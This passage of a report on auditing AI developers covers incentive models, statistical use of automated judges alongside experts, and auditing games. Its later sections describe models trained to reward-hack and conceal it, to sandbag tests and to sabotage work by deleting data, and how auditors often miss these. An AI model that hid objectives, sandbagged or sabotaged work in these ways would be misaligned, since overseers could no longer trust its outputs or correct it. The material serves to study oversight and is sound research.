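A larger fine reduces auditing but not violations. If the fine rises from 100 to 120, a 75% chance of discovery is enough to deter the developer, so with s = 0.5 the audit rate falls from 0.89 to 0.56. The violation rate stays the same because it depends only on what makes an audit worthwhile to the auditor. A quarter of violations now go undiscovered, and their number rises from 1.8 to 4.5 per 100 developers. The fine would have to reach 180 before evaluations that catch half of all violations could deter them without audits.

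Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same pattern in a game between two AI models, one that answers questions and one that decides whether to audit the answers. In their equilibrium, the penalty for a bad answer affects only how often the auditing model audits, and the rate of bad answers depends on the auditing model's own payoffs. They add that training won't in general settle at this equilibrium, so they adjust the rewards as the models learn. On programming tasks, this cut false answers by as much as 52% compared with their best baselines. Regulators and developers also adjust gradually, and may swing between lax and strict periods instead of settling at the rates in the table.

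An uncommitted auditor does better when it has a stronger reason to investigate. If finding a violation were worth 40 to it instead of 20, or if an audit cost 0.9 instead of 1.8, it would investigate when it saw a one in twenty chance of a violation. With s = 0.5, violations would fall from 18 to about 10 per 100 developers and undiscovered ones from 1.8 to about 1, while the audit rate after clean results would stay the same. Tools that cut the cost of an expert audit are therefore more useful here than bigger fines, at least until fines are large enough to deter violations through the evaluations alone.

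### Promising the audits in advance

If the auditor announces an audit rate in advance and keeps to it, every developer complies once the rate is high enough that breaking the rule would bring an expected loss. That rate is just above 0.89 when s = 0.5 and just above 0.56 when s = 0.8. Better evaluations then have the effect their supporters hope for, reducing the number of audits from 89 to 56 per 100 developers with no increase in violations.

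When s = 0.8, keeping the promise takes 56 audits, compared with the 40 that the uncommitted auditor would carry out. The extra 16 audits cost about 29 and prevent 3.6 violations that would have gone undiscovered. That is about 8 per violation, and the auditor values finding one at 20. The extra audits also prevent the 32 violations that someone would have discovered. But none of the 56 audits finds a violation, and the auditor has to explain this to whoever sets its budget.

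*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, the 2026 work on benefit systems, gives an example in which auditing just above the threshold is far better than auditing just below it. Half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. Someone who claims 2 dishonestly pays a penalty of 4 if audited, so lying brings 2 − 4p on average when the agency audits a share p of the higher claims. Honesty brings 1, so the threshold is p = 1/4. Below it everyone claims 2, and the agency's payoff is at most 0.25 per applicant. Just above it everyone is honest, and the payoff is almost 1.875. At exactly 1/4 applicants are indifferent, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* cautiously assumes they do whatever is worst for the agency. A regulator that doesn't know developers' gains precisely should leave a margin, since auditing slightly too much reduces its payoff only a little,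 while auditing slightly too little can lose most of it.

Commitment also restores the ordinary effect of fines. In the benefits model, a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the agency worse off, because the agency can reduce its audit rate in proportion and still deter as much cheating.

### Deciding before the result is known

*Timing of Verification Procedures* (Strausz, 2005) gives two reasons why audit promises are hard to enforce. Outsiders can't see how hard an auditor looked, and they can't easily tell whether it audited at the random rate it had agreed to. Strausz points out that many contracts allow for checks without specifying how often they will happen.

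Strausz compares two ways of checking an employee that cost the same and are equally accurate. With monitoring, the principal decides whether to check while the employee is working, and with auditing, it decides after learning how the project turned out. In his example, the principal can watch a video camera live or record the footage and consult it later. A principal that can commit in advance never does worse by auditing, since it could always ignore the outcome. But if the principal can't commit, the extra information can do harm.

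Suppose an employee who works always succeeds, one who shirks succeeds half the time, and 80% of employees work. A check costs 1 and lets the principal withhold the bonus from a shirker. Before the outcome is known, the chance that an employee shirked is one in five, so a check pays for itself if the bonus is at least 5. A success lowers that chance to one in nine, so the bonus must then be at least 9 to justify a check.

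A principal that cannot commit to its audits in advance will therefore never audit successes alone, because any stakes that justify auditing a success justify auditing a failure even more. This is a problem for both the developer's-prudence and the multitask arguments for auditing good results, since both need a principal that keeps its promises.

An uncommitted principal can audit failures only. In Strausz's model, this threat can deter all shirking, so no failures occur and the principal never pays for an audit. But the bonuses must be large, because an agent who shirked would still succeed half the time and escape the audit. Honest work must also never fail. Strausz notes that if it failed even occasionally, the principal could no longer get everyone to work. Careful AI developers do sometimes get bad test results, so a regulator shouldn't count on this solution.

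Strausz interprets monitoring as a way for the principal to commit itself not to act on additional news. In the inspection game, suppose the auditor has to choose which developers to examine before it sees any automated results, and gets credit for every violation its experts find, including those that the evaluations also catch. An audit is then worthwhile when 20 × 0.9 × v is at least 1.8, so the violation rate v is 0.1, however good the evaluations are. Undiscovered violations stay at 1 per 100 developers instead of rising to 3.6. This isn't as good as a promise that everyone believes, but it requires only a rule about when the auditor chooses and what it gets credit for. An audit calendar fixed before testing begins would provide most of the benefit, and so would an embedded evaluator whose work plan doesn't depend on benchmark scores.

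### The case for random audits

In Dye's model, the regulator gains nothing from unpredictable audits, but only because the developer can't manipulate its results. Unpredictability becomes valuable if a developer can arrange a clean result.

At s = 0.8, the promised audit rate is 0.56. If the auditor published a list of the 56 developers out of 100 that it would visit, the other 44 would face only the evaluations. An 80% chance of discovery is too low to deter them, so all 44 would break the rule and about 9 violations would go undiscovered. A lottery with the same number of audits deters everyone. Predictable timing also weakens deterrence, because a developer that knows auditors come every March can tidy up in February.

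A lottery can also make the promise easier to check. If an outside body draws the names using a public source of random numbers, anyone can see whether the auditor visited the developers that were drawn. This answers one of Strausz's objections but not the other, because auditors who expect to find nothing may still audit carelessly. Rechecking a sample of the audits that found nothing would address this, but would take even more expert time.

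*Dynamic Monitoring Design* examines whether the monitoring rate should stay constant over the years when a principal can commit to a monitoring plan, dismiss the employee, and pay for more precise signals. The best plan produces rare, informative signals at random moments. With frequent small signals, the employee could keep track of how secure their job was and adjust their effort accordingly. Rare signals reveal less about job security, and each is clear enough to justify immediate dismissal.

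In the main version of the model, where the employee must always work hard, the signals become more precise and less frequent over time. Longer-serving employees have more to lose from dismissal, so a smaller chance of it is enough to keep them working hard. The frequency of signals falls so quickly that some employees are never dismissed. In a variant where the principal sometimes accepts shirking, the employee serves a trial period, then may be dismissed or get a permanent job that requires no further effort.

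For AI, this would mean frequent, fairly light audits of a new developer and rarer, deeper ones of a developer with a long clean record. But a clean record with weak models would be a poor reason to audit less often, because the employee in *Dynamic Monitoring Design* does the same job throughout, while an AI developer's next model may be much more dangerous than its last. A regulator could treat a developer as new after each large jump in capability and return to frequent audits.

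### A fixed number of auditors

A promised audit rate is credible only if the auditor has enough staff to keep it when things go wrong. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* distinguishes between an agency that can buy unlimited audits at a fixed price and one with a fixed budget of audits. With a fixed budget, each cheater's chance of being audited can fall as more agents cheat.

If there are 100 applicants in the same example and all are honest, 50 claim the higher payment, and auditing slightly more than a quarter of those claims takes about 13 audits. But if all 100 claim it, 13 audits cover only 13% of the claims, so liars profit and have no reason to stop. To rule this out, the agency needs capacity for more than 25 audits, although it will normally use about half of that. With less capacity, universal lying is possible under every audit policy.

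Something similar could happen in the inspection game if experts had to confirm every flagged result before the regulator could act. With s = 0.8, 56 audits per 100 developers are enough when everyone complies. If everyone broke the rule, the evaluations would flag 80 developers, the experts could confirm only 56 cases, and developers would still gain by violating. Deterring violations in that situation would take capacity for more than 91 audits. The comparison is limited because the benefits model assumes so many applicants that no single one affects the others' chances, while there are only a handful of leading AI developers. Still, it gives a reason to keep some expert hours free even if incidents are predictable.

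An agency might also adjust its audit rates after seeing the whole batch of claims, for instance by auditing more when suspiciously many people claim the higher payment. When each audit has a fixed price, this brings no gain over rates set in advance, provided that penalties rise no faster than payments in percentage terms. A penalty equal to a multiple of the payment plus a fixed fee meets that condition. A regulator with enough money can therefore publish simple rates and leave them unchanged. These rates can still differ between high and low claims, so the regulator can audit some automated results more than others. With a fixed budget, however, the threat of concentrating every available audit on a suspicious surge in high claims helps keep applicants honest.

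### When more information weakens oversight

Extra information can also do harm by giving the overseer too much discretion. Zhu (2019), *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?*, starts with a signal that is either good or bad and a punishment after every bad one. Suppose taking care lowers a developer's payoff by 1. A rare but reliable alarm goes off for 20% of careless developers and 1% of careful ones. The punishment must be at least 1/(0.20 − 0.01), or about 5.3, to make care worthwhile, and a careful developer loses 0.05 on average to false alarms. A noisy alarm goes off for 90% of careless developers and 50% of careful ones. A punishment of 2.5 is then enough, but a careful developer loses 1.25 on average, over twenty times as much.

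Zhu calls the gap between the two alarm rates incentive power. The noisy alarm has more incentive power but is still a much worse instrument. Problems arise when the principal sees the signals privately and decides what to report. In Zhu's main model, a contract based on rare bad news works well. He then adds a continuous stream of noisy information about effort. The principal would do better to ignore this information but can't credibly promise to, because once the contract is running, the principal can use it to get more effort from the employee. The employee foresees this and accepts only a contract that leaves the principal unable to punish, so effort falls to zero.

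His remedy is to collect less information by sampling performance occasionally instead of recording it all the time. Recording everything and looking at it occasionally doesn't help, because the principal still gets the same noisy details. The nearest case in AI oversight is a regulator that has wide discretion over sanctions and receives a live feed of a developer's internal logs. Developers might respond by bargaining for weak sanctions or narrow access.

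Whether better monitoring can make things worse in these models depends on how they define equilibrium. In earlier work on private monitoring, it never does. Zhu uses a stricter definition, on the grounds that the usual one lets the principal make promises it wouldn't keep. The risk is smaller if the regulator has to publish its evidence or defend its sanctions in court, since the information is then no longer private.

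### Where the experts should look

A regulator must decide what to examine in an audit as well as how often to audit. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) study this decision for lenders whose credit-scoring models are too complex for a regulator to understand in full. They treat each part of the scoring model as a separate hidden action, as in the multitask problem, and ask which parts the regulator should see. Alternatively, the regulator could restrict lenders in advance to models simple enough to understand completely.

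They tested the options on credit-bureau data, using a scoring model built from more than 500 variables on over 200,000 borrowers. One regulator in the exercise wanted equal approval rates across groups. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Requiring a simple model reduced this gap by only 1 point and made predictions considerably worse. Allowing the complex model but auditing a short summary of its average behaviour cut the gap to 0.9 points. When the summary focused on the variables most closely tied to group differences, the gap almost disappeared and the predictions remained good.

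The advance restriction is the better choice only if the regulator's preferred model is easier to describe simply than the difference between what the regulator and the lender want. That usually requires either a very large conflict of interest or a task that a simple model does nearly as well as a complex one. Otherwise, Blattner and colleagues argue, the restriction removes the lender's bias but leaves a model that can't adapt to new circumstances. Judging the lender purely by results doesn't solve the problem either, because an honest lender might then turn down every risky applicant in case a recession made its record look bad.

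In an audit that gives a balanced picture of everything a developer does, experts will spend much of their time on areas where the developer and the regulator want the same thing. They would learn more by examining decisions where safety costs the developer money, such as whether to delay a release or add a filter that annoys customers. But an AI regulator, unlike the lending regulator, knows in advance only some of the areas where its interests and the developer's diverge, so it has reason to reserve part of its random audits for a general review.

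Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, consider the timing of such checks. A regulator can write rules about how a company trains a model, about the finished model before release, or about the results of using it. They see the most promise in rules about the finished model. Human decision-making allows no equivalent, since nobody can inspect all of a loan officer's future decisions beforehand. Such rules let the regulator judge a company on what it controlled rather than on its luck, and a check before release can prevent the harm altogether.

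It may also be the most expensive kind of check, because it can require access to the training data and studying a complicated system closely. One way to save money is to set the rule for the finished model but check compliance only if something later goes wrong. Gillis and colleagues treat this as legitimate, and it may be sensible for a lender. It is much less attractive for an AI model that could cause a catastrophe, because the developer may be unable to pay for the damage, and the threat of a later audit would then deter it too little.

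## How many expert judgements an automated evaluation can replace

The incentive models take the quality of an automated evaluation as given, but an auditor can measure it for the narrower task of estimating a single quantity, such as the share of a model's answers that are harmful. For this task, statistical theory gives the best mix of automated scores and expert judgements, and the number of expert judgements that the automated evaluation saves.

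The software is often another language model, which evaluators call a judge. It reads each answer and decides whether it is harmful.

### Correcting automated scores with a random sample

Automated scores give a biased estimate when the judge's errors don't cancel out. If the judge misses more harmful answers than it wrongly flags harmless ones, the estimated rate of harmful answers will be too low, and scoring more answers only makes the wrong figure look more certain. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists several systematic errors, including sensitivity to the wording of the judge's instructions and to the position of an answer. According to the paper, most existing evaluation systems either treat the judge's output as the truth or rely on rough fixes such as asking it several times.

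Experts can measure an automated judge's bias by judging a random sample of the same answers. Suppose the judge flags 8% of 10,000 answers as harmful. Taken at face value, this puts the harmful rate between 7.5% and 8.5%. Experts judge a random 500 of these answers without seeing the flags. They find 60 harmful answers (12%), while the judge flagged 45 of the 500 (9%). The judge's rate is therefore about 3 percentage points too low, and the corrected estimate is 8 + 3 = 11%.

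The experts' sample alone would have given 12%. But a higher share of answers was flagged in the sample than in the full set, so the sample probably had a higher share of harmful answers too, and the corrected estimate adjusts for this. If the judge flagged 40 of the 60 harmful answers, the margin of error falls from 2.8 points to 2.0. Experts working alone would need about 1,000 judgements to reach the same margin.

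Survey statisticians call this two-phase sampling. They take a cheap measurement of a large sample, then an expensive measurement of part of it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea for predictions from any machine-learning system, and its title has become the usual name for the method in AI evaluation. The paper's confidence intervals are valid without assumptions about how the system works, because the expert sample measures the system's errors whatever their cause. The expert sample does have to represent all the answers being evaluated. If experts pick the answers that look interesting, they will measure the system's bias on those answers instead of its bias overall.

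A correction that works for one model may also fail for the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares models' accuracy in subjects such as law and engineering. Some uncorrected comparisons between two models came out right, but only because the judge's errors happened to be about the same size for both. When Mistral Large judged engineering answers, applying one shared correction to both models substantially exaggerated the difference in their accuracy. An auditor therefore has to pay for a new sample of expert judgements for every new model.

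### Dividing a budget between scores and judgements

Let σ² be the variance of the expert judgements from one answer to another, and let ρ be the correlation between expert judgements and automated scores. The scores then predict a share ρ² of the variance and leave 1 − ρ² unexplained. All N automatically scored answers help to estimate the predictable part, but only the n answers that experts also judge help with the rest. The variance of the corrected estimate is

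σ²(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²σ²/N.

This assumes that the auditor gives the automated scores the best weight. The simplest correction always gives them full weight, which can be worse than ignoring them if the judge is poor. *PPI++* (2023) presents a method that estimates the best weight from the data, so that a poor judge's scores count for little.

The auditor pays c_h for each expert judgement and c_a for each automated score. An extra dollar spent on experts buys 1/c_h judgements and lowers the variance by σ²(1 − ρ²)/(n²c_h). Spent on automated scores, it lowers the variance by ρ²σ²/(N²c_a). If one figure is larger, the auditor should move money towards it, so at the best division the two are equal. This gives

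n/N = √((1 − ρ²)c_a/(ρ²c_h)).

As an invented example, suppose ρ is 0.8, an expert judgement costs $200, an automated score costs $0.50 and the budget is $50,000. The ratio of expert judgements to automated scores is then √(0.36 × 0.5/(0.64 × 200)) = 0.0375, or about one to 27. The budget buys about 234 expert judgements and 6,250 automated scores, which give an estimate as precise as one from about 610 expert judgements alone. Without the automated scores, the budget would buy only 250 expert judgements. If 10% of the model's answers are harmful, adding the automated scores reduces the margin of error from 3.7 percentage points to 2.4.

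The table repeats the calculation for better and worse judges. The last column shows how many expert judgements the auditor would need to match the precision of 250 expert judgements used alone.

| Correlation, ρ | Expert judgements for $50,000 | Automated scores for $50,000 | Equivalent in expert judgements alone | Expert judgements needed to match 250 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 243 | 2,810 | 315 | 193 |
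| 0.71 | 238 | 4,760 | 454 | 131 |
| 0.8 | 234 | 6,250 | 610 | 96 |
| 0.9 | 227 | 9,360 | 1,081 | 52 |
| 0.95 | 217 | 13,200 | 1,932 | 28 |

With a fixed budget, a better automated judge makes the estimate more precise but barely reduces the number of expert judgements, which falls from 243 to 217 across the whole table. It frees expert time for other work only if the auditor decides that the estimate is already precise enough. If each judgement takes an hour, 234 of them would use more than half of the 400 hours in the invented case, all to estimate one rate for one model. An estimate only as precise as one from 250 expert judgements would take 96 hours.

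Cheaper automated scores make little difference. Even if they were free, the auditor could eliminate only the second term of the variance, so each expert judgement would be worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) judgements made without the software. With ρ at 0.8 this limit is about 2.8, and $50,000 would buy the precision of 694 expert judgements instead of 610. Halving the cost of an expert judgement would raise the 610 to about 1,160. An auditor in this position should therefore spend its development money on tools that help experts judge faster before it looks for a cheaper automated judge.

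### When the judge is no better than the model

How large ρ can be depends on how good the judge is compared with the model it judges. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider pass-or-fail scores, including those from safety tests. If the judge's rate of agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the model's pass rate, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) is at most 2. This means that no unbiased method that uses a random sample can save more than half the expert labels, however many automated scores it has.

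When that condition holds, the example with ρ = 0.8 (ρ² = 0.64) cannot occur, and $50,000 could buy at most the precision of about 454 expert judgements.

For a fairly safe model, a judge needs a very high agreement rate to avoid the bound. If 98% of the model's answers are harmless, the judge must agree with the experts on more than 98% of them, since a useless judge that called every answer harmless would reach 98%. If 200 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and a judge catches 160 of them and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones, it agrees with the experts 99.2% of the time and has a ρ of about 0.8, as in the example. An agreement rate of 95% would be well below the 98% threshold, even though it would sound impressive.

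Dorner and colleagues also calculated the limit for real judges. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it was below two, often far below, except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where human experts had compared chatbots' answers, the limit with GPT-4 as the judge came close to two in some cases but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat. Newer judges don't remove the problem, because auditors most want to test the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

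The bound doesn't apply if judging is much easier than the task. Software can check whether an AI agent deleted a file without permission, even if the agent is far more capable than the software. But deciding whether a model's laboratory instructions would work may take as much knowledge of biology as writing them. Automated scores should therefore save more expert time on the first kind of question, and an auditor could account for this by estimating ρ separately for each risk.

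### Sending experts the doubtful answers

Experts can also save time by concentrating on answers where the judge is likely to be wrong. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this on a fixed budget. If every answer has the same chance of expert review, the best review rate matches the formula above, provided the auditor first rescales the judge's scores to fit the expert judgements. If the chance can vary, it should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on each answer, up to a threshold above which experts review every answer.

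Suppose the expected squared error is 0.01 for the 80% of answers that are easy to judge and 0.25 for the other 20%. The square roots are 0.1 and 0.5, so a hard answer should be five times as likely to be reviewed as an easy one. When automated scores are plentiful, this achieves the same precision as uniform sampling with about 44% fewer expert judgements. To keep the estimate unbiased, the auditor has to give more weight to corrections from answers that were less likely to be reviewed, so a correction counts ten times if its answer had a one in ten chance. Every answer needs some chance of review, even if the judge seems certain about it.

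In one test, the researchers used side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. Active selection reached a typical error of 5 percentage points with about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone needed. However, the expensive rater was itself an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which voted ten times on each comparison. The cheap rater was a smaller model trained to predict those votes. On question-answering data with human labels, active selection was only slightly better than uniform sampling. The main weakness was the cheap rater's estimate of its own uncertainty, and selecting by its true errors would often have done considerably better.

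To set these rates, the auditor has to know roughly how good the judge is. When Angelopoulos and colleagues had no similar data, they had the expensive rater label the first 200 items. That is most of the 234 expert judgements in the example, although those labels still count towards the estimate. The auditor could instead use figures from an earlier model. If those figures were wrong, the auditor would waste some money, but the estimate would stay unbiased because experts would still measure the judge's errors on the new model. Reusing the earlier model's bias correction is much riskier, because the calculation would then leave out the judge's errors on the new model.

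Active selection also needs the bias correction to work, according to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), which covers the related problem of picking the best few candidates from a larger set. With the same budget, correcting for bias raised the share of top candidates found from 0.50 to 0.61, and adding active selection raised it to 0.82.

### Certifying that experts can stay out

An auditor may want not only a rate but also a rule for deciding which automated results are reliable enough to accept without expert review. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, ask how many expert evaluations it takes to certify such a rule. In their set-up, one AI model proposes an answer and another, the verifier, scores it and gives feedback for the next attempt. The rule sets the score needed for release and the number of attempts allowed. If no attempt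 passes, the case goes to a human expert.

Suppose an organisation is testing a single rule and tolerates errors in 5% of released answers. If experts check 45 of those answers and find no errors, the organisation can approve the rule with 90% confidence, because a rule with a 5% error rate would pass this check only about 10% of the time (0.95^45 = 0.099). In practice, experts will find some errors, and testing many rules at once requires stricter standards because one of them could pass by luck.

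The number of evaluations needed depends mostly on the margin between the rule's true error rate and the tolerance. It grows with the inverse square of that margin, so halving the margin requires about four times as many evaluations. In Cho and Sun's simulations, a margin of 5 points took 600 evaluations and a margin of 1 point took 16,300. They also prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case, even with unlimited extra runs of the AI models. The proof compares situations in which the verifier passes everything and the answers look identical, so only experts could tell good quality from bad. A judge with a high measured correlation is more useful than such a verifier, but measuring the correlation takes expert judgements.

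Their case study used questions about company financial reports, with a tolerance of 5%. One of the procedure's 30 possible rules released about a quarter of the answers with an error rate of 1.2%. With 1,000 evaluations, the procedure approved this rule in only 3 of 30 trials and sent every question to experts in the other 27. With 5,000 evaluations, it approved the rule in 29 trials. Few of the first 1,000 evaluations were relevant to this rule, because most concerned answers that it would not have released. On a set of harder questions, 800 evaluations weren't enough to approve any rule at the 5% tolerance.

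The verifier was not reliable enough to use alone. Rules that released an answer after several consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95 covered 77% to 87% of the questions, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong.

The 5,000 evaluations in this study saved experts from handling about 24% of later questions. If an evaluation takes as long as answering a question, experts recover the time spent on evaluations only after about 21,000 further questions. A bank with a steady flow of routine enquiries might reach that number, but an auditor of AI developers probably wouldn't if each case is a model release. Cho and Sun's guarantee also requires the generator and verifier to stay the same after certification. The approach is better suited to frequent, repetitive work, such as deciding which of a developer's millions of logged conversations need a human reader.

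### Rare failures

These calculations are about averages, and they are much less helpful for very rare failures. Suppose the judge flags only 10 of 6,250 answers. Experts check all 10 and confirm that 6 are harmful. They then spend their remaining 224 judgements on a random sample of unflagged answers and find no harmful ones. At 95% confidence, up to 1.3% of the unflagged answers, or about 83, could still be harmful, so the total could be from 6 to about 89. If the judge scored another 100,000 answers, the experts would have more flagged cases to study, but the upper limit on the share of unflagged answers that are harmful would still be 1.3%.

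The judge described earlier also becomes less useful as models get safer. It caught 160 of 200 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 40 of the other 9,800. Suppose the next model gives only 20 harmful answers in 10,000, and the judge's error rates stay the same. It will catch 16 of them and wrongly flag about 41 harmless ones. The correlation falls from 0.8 to below 0.5, and each expert judgement is then worth at most 1.3 judgements made without the software, down from 2.7.

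One confirmed case of a model giving effective help with a weapon could be reason enough to stop a release. For failures this severe, experts may do better to search for a single case, using automated tests to help decide where to look, than to estimate the failure rate.

### Errors that experts and software share

Everything so far assumes that the expert judgements are correct. If experts and software both overlook the same flaw, such as a well-hidden fault in a program, the correction will not account for it. The correlation between their scores may even look high because both make the same mistake. Experts who see the automated score before they judge can repeat its mistakes, so they should judge without it. If the model recognises the whole exercise as a test, experts and software will both score answers that don't represent its usual behaviour.

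Adding a second judge from another company may not help much. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) notes that earlier research found errors in the same directions across different families of models, although its own experiments used only one family. Some of the evidence on how many expert judgements software can replace also comes from studies with few expert judgements in them. In that paper, human experts scored only 15 of the 54 sets of code, and a model calibrated against them labelled the other 39. In the Chatbot Arena test, an AI model was used in place of the expert. Cho and Sun took their labels from a corrected automatic grader, with ambiguous cases going to a researcher. Such studies may overstate the savings, because human experts are less predictable than software.

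### A developer that adapts to the test

A developer that trains its model against the judge can also greatly weaken the correlation. Suppose the model starts with the 200 harmful answers of which the judge caught 160, and training removes 150 of those 160. The model now gives 50 harmful answers in 10,000. The judge catches 10 of them and still wrongly flags 40 harmless answers. The model has become safer, but the correlation has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2. The judge's scores are now almost useless, and an auditor that relied on the old correlation would buy far too few expert judgements.

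A random expert sample drawn after the developer has finished the model would reveal the change and keep the estimate unbiased, but it would not protect against a developer that adapts to the tasks themselves. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark can also be trained on, and that even secret test tasks may closely resemble those in the training set. The model may then do better on the auditor's tasks than it would in ordinary use. More expert judgements of the same answers can't correct that, so the auditor would need new tasks or evidence from the model's actual use.

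## Tests of automated and human auditors on AI models

The sampling formulas assume that expert judgements are correct. To test how good auditors are, researchers run auditing games, in which they plant a flaw in a model and ask people or software to find it without telling them what it is. Unlike in a real audit, the researchers know what the flaw is, so they can count misses as well as finds.

### Searching for a hidden objective

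In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game on a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Anthropic had also trained the model to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four human teams found it. Four attempts are very few, however, because even if such teams succeeded only a quarter of the time, at least three out of four would succeed in about one game in twenty.

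People who have learned the answer can't repeat the test, so more human attempts are hard to get. An AI agent can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an agent that investigated the same model. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal calculations. The human teams had similar tools, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*.

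A single run of the agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. The agent tended to settle on an early idea and stick to it. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If the runs had been independent, the chance of at least one finding the objective would have been 43% with four runs and 75% with ten. So the runs probably tended to fail in the same ways, or the combining step discarded some correct answers. In both cases, adding runs helps less than the single-run rate would suggest. The 42% may also overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent.

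Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. An outside auditor can use these only if the developer grants access.

Anthropic built two other agents. One writes and runs tests for a behaviour that researchers specify, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other looks for unspecified problems by holding hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a human had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. VentureBeat reports that both agents struggled with subtle behaviours, such as self-promotion and deliberately poor research work, and with a hard-to-provoke habit of hard-coding answers to software tests.

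### Comparing auditing tools

Sheshadri and colleagues tested an auditing agent on many more models. They took 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations about AI safety and a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and planted each one using four combinations of training methods. This gave them 56 models, all trained not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of a run it could name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if another AI model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour.

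Three of the tools try to draw out unusual behaviour by having the model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or finish a reply that the auditor started.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three tools, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and one of the three tools, with another AI model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
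| Chat and reports from Petri, a separate auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that alters the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three tools did not help until a second model used them properly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Extra evidence could also do harm. Agents that read Petri's reports asked the model roughly a third as many questions themselves, and half of these agents asked about ideas taken from the reports. In one case the reports plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, but the agents mistook this for sycophancy and gave the wrong answer.

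A human auditor would still have to check the agent's guesses. At ten guesses a run and a 58% success rate, the auditor would check about 17 guesses for each planted behaviour found, compared with about 28 for ordinary chat. Checking a guess is much quicker than thinking of it, so this may be a good use of an expert's time.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a real flaw, so a regulator shouldn't plan its staffing around the 58% figure.

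The same behaviour can be easy to find in one test and hard to find in another. Self-promotion gave the agents of 2025 trouble, but in this test the agent reliably found it through ordinary chat. Interpretability tools, which had been very useful in the hidden-objective game, did worse than the best prompting tools. But none of the 13 sets of tools included a search of the training data, so the comparison omits one of the two tools that Anthropic had found most valuable. An auditor negotiating access would therefore be wrong to conclude from these results that chatting with a model is enough.

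### An expert reading what the software found

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to Anthropic's own practice, in which an expert works from an auditing agent's output. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and included two models without this training. The agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 instructions. Sam Bowman, a co-author who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

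He classed all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had usually recognised the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them.

For example, suppose 10 out of 2,100 conversations score 9 for bad behaviour and the rest score 2. The average is 2.03, which nobody would notice, but a list sorted by score would put the ten at the top. Bowman found most of his evidence by reading high-scoring conversations, including those that the agent had marked as bizarre. An auditor who uses average scores to decide which models experts review will therefore miss rare but blatant misconduct. It would be better to send experts the worst individual results from every model, including those with good averages.

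Two hours is very little time for auditing five models, but these models made no attempt to hide. Catching all three saboteurs is also compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, since an auditor with that rate would catch all three about one time in twenty. The comparison was in one respect harder than a real audit, because the two innocent models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones. All three saboteurs would have stood out from the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the agent's scores alone.

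Audits can fail when models hide their abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute in which two of five models sandbagged during tests. The other three were honest but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. A team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified only one correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and accusing all three honest models. After another 80 person-hours, when it could train the models further, the team identified the sandbagger it had missed but still had only two of the five right, the same score it would have got by accusing every model.

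The 240 hours spent in this game were more than half of the 400 in the invented case, but they produced no reliable answer. One team and a handful of deliberately difficult models can't give a general success rate, and the people who built the models knew roughly what the auditors would try. But the result suggests that experts need more than extra time with a model's answers when the model may be hiding something. Further training brought out the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models, although it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. It worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it, so Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it for removal.

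### AI help for inexperienced auditors

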